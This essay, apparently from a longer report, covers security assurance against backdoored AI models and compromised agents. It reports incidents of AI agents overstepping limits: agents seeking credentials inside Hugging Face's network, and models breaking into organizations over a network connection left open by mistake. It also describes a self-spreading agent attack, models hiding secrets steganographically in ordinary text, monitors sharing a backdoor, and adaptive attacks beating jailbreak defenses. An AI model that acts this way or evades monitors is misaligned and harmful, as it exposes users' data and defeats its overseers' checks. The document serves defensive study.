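In at least one experiment, enforced limits worked much better than written ones. Researchers tested AgentWorm, a self-spreading attack, on the agent program OpenClaw. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. A sandbox that kept agents from changing settings on the host computer stopped the full infection in every test. None of the 82 public configurations the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on.

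In the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents gained write access to some of Hugging Face's source code and tried to make its automated build system search for more credentials. The company's execution policies blocked the dangerous part of this attempt. This limited the damage but did not prevent the intrusion, because the agents had already got far into the network.

Strict limits make agents less useful. CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test while maintaining its security guarantee. Someone also has to write the rules and correctly decide which inputs to trust.

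Records have to be outside the agent's control, or a compromised agent could alter them. Even complete records may not reveal a leak. In the TrojanStego experiment, researchers trained models to hide a 32-bit secret in ordinary-looking text. A receiver recovered the secret 87% of the time from one answer and over 97% from three. A log would preserve every word of those answers, but a reader would have trouble telling them from normal ones.

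### Separating the roles

The checks on XZ Utils were less independent than they looked because Jia Tan wrote code, received the fuzzing service's reports and made the release archives. Checks on a model would have the same weakness if one engineer could change the training data, adjust the filters, choose the evaluations and upload the weights.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve changes to datasets and filters, and that more than one approve each release. Applied to all four stages of the work, the principle would look like this:

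| Stage | Power to keep separate | Check by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Data | People who supply examples don't control the filters | Testers add known malicious examples to see whether the filters catch them |
| Training | People who run the training can't change approved data alone | Logs that they can't edit record the data and saved weights |
| Evaluation | People who built the model don't choose all the tests | An outside group supplies tools and test cases |
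| Publication | The person who uploads the weights doesn't decide whether they passed | A second person compares the released file with the evaluated one |

Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the filters among several teams, so that no single insider understands them all. They admit that this would slow the work, might make the filters worse, and would give more power to the few people who know the whole system.

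Dividing roles among several people gives little protection if one person can overrule them all. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls and can explain unusual access as a business need. A LessWrong post, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, recommends that nobody, including executives, get access to the training pipeline on trust. It also advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the models they evaluate.

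That advice matters more when the evaluator is itself an AI model. A monitor built from the same base model as the one it checks could contain the same backdoor and fail to flag the payload. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* proposes testing whether backdoors survive the training that turns a model into a safety classifier, a program that flags harmful text. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check one another's work. This helps against an insider at one company, but the models could still share a backdoor if their developers collected the same poisoned web pages.

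Lins and colleagues describe in-toto, a framework for recording who did what in software development. It makes specific people responsible for each step between source code and release, then verifies that the steps form an unbroken chain. Such a chain could connect a model's dataset to its saved weights, evaluation and release. But Jia Tan would have been an approved person in XZ's chain, so each important step would need a second person. Lins and colleagues cite a stronger arrangement at Tor, an anonymity network, where a majority of a small group of personally known operators must agree on which servers belong to the network.

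### Three claims about the same model

Suppose a bank wants to use a developer's model and asks whether it contains a backdoor. No current method can justify the answer "The model has no backdoor." A single working trigger would refute that claim, so tests would have to provide evidence about every possible input, which Goldwasser and colleagues' signature construction makes infeasible. Clean data and a correct training program wouldn't justify the claim either, because the same researchers showed how to hide a backdoor in the random numbers used to train a model.

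A report of the search is enough to support the claim "No backdoor was found", but the claim's value depends entirely on that search. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a test in which auditors looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The auditors who succeeded could inspect both the weights and the training data. A team that could only query the model failed, and could truthfully have reported that it found nothing. Such a report would still be true if someone discovered a backdoor the next day, but it would be useless to a bank relying on it.

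A supportable claim includes the rate at which the search method finds planted backdoors: "Method M found no class C backdoors in this model. In a blind test, it found *d*% of those planted in copies of the model." To measure *d*, an independent team could make 120 copies of the model and plant a class C backdoor in 60 of them. The other 60 would get similar but harmless training, so that auditors couldn't succeed just by noticing that a copy had been changed. The auditors would apply M without knowing which copies had backdoors, then apply it in the same way to the original.

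If M found 57 of the 60 backdoors, *d* would be 95%, although the true rate for such backdoors could be from about 86% to 99%. The harmless copies would show how often M raises false alarms, though they might not be clean, since any backdoor in the original would also be in every copy. If M flagged nearly all of them, the auditors would have to find out whether M was unreliable or the original had a backdoor.

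The result should change the bank's estimate by an amount that depends on *d*. If the chance of a class C backdoor was *p* before the search, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the chance after a negative result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

With *p* at 1% and *d* at 95%, this is about 0.05%. But if there was also a 1% chance of a backdoor that M can't detect, the total chance falls only from 2% to about 1.1%, and almost all of that is the chance of a backdoor outside class C.

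The definition of class C therefore matters as much as *d*. It has to specify how the team planted the backdoors and what triggers and payloads it used. Forethought's agenda describes planted behavior on two scales. One runs from a narrow trigger to a model that continuously assesses its situation, and the other from one fixed action to actions the model chooses. Nearly all the backdoors in the test of Microsoft's scanner were at the narrow end of both scales, with a fixed phrase as the trigger and a fixed payload. Microsoft cautions that the scanner may miss other kinds, such as triggers inserted to identify copies of a model.

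Planted samples may not resemble a real attacker's work, and there are few real cases to imitate. Banerjee and Aarne cite one from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. They write that DeepSeek's R1 model trained on this text and that users could then bypass the model's safety rules, but their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Matsuoka's review found no public forensic confirmation of a backdoor in any released model's weights.

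Real attackers may also study M before they choose a backdoor. Matsuoka cites a study of 12 defenses against jailbreaks and malicious instructions, many of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A backdoor detector could fail in the same way, although the study didn't test any. A fairer test would give the planting team full details of M and reward it for each backdoor that M missed.

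Other discoveries could undermine the claim even if M had no flaws. The planting team might have leaked which copies it had changed. The real backdoor might date from pretraining and leave different traces from one the team added by fine-tuning a finished model. The developer might have updated the weights since the test, so the claim would apply to a model the bank wasn't using.

### Deciding without certainty

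The bank could fairly object that it asked a yes-or-no question and got a percentage that applies only to class C. A skilled attacker would choose something outside that class, so the claim gives the least assurance against the attackers the bank most fears. But if the bank insisted on a stronger claim, it couldn't use any model.

The bank can limit the harm that would follow if the claim were wrong. Matsuoka recommends building systems whose secrets and data stay safe even if the model is malicious. He compares several arrangements. A chat model on a local computer, without tools or a network connection, can produce misleading text but can't delete anything. An agent in an isolated, disposable workspace can ruin that workspace, but the owner can restore it from a saved copy. A fleet of agents with shared memory, broad permissions and no separate backups is exposed to every route in his analysis.

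The same evidence could be enough to justify the isolated agent but far too weak to justify the fleet. Most companies can tolerate a 1% chance of losing a day's work, but not of losing every file and backup.

This reply depends on the limits being real. Anthropic's models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the connection open, and the models broke into the three organizations. The bank would have to test its restrictions by trying to break them with the agent's own permissions.

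Restrictions also do little when the harm is in the text the model writes. If the bank uses the model to write software, a planted flaw can enter its systems the same way good code does, when a programmer accepts it. The bank can have people and other models review the code, but they may miss a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake. For this use, the bank would have to rely more on the test with planted backdoors, and class C would have to include models that write subtly insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on only six models trained to write insecure code.
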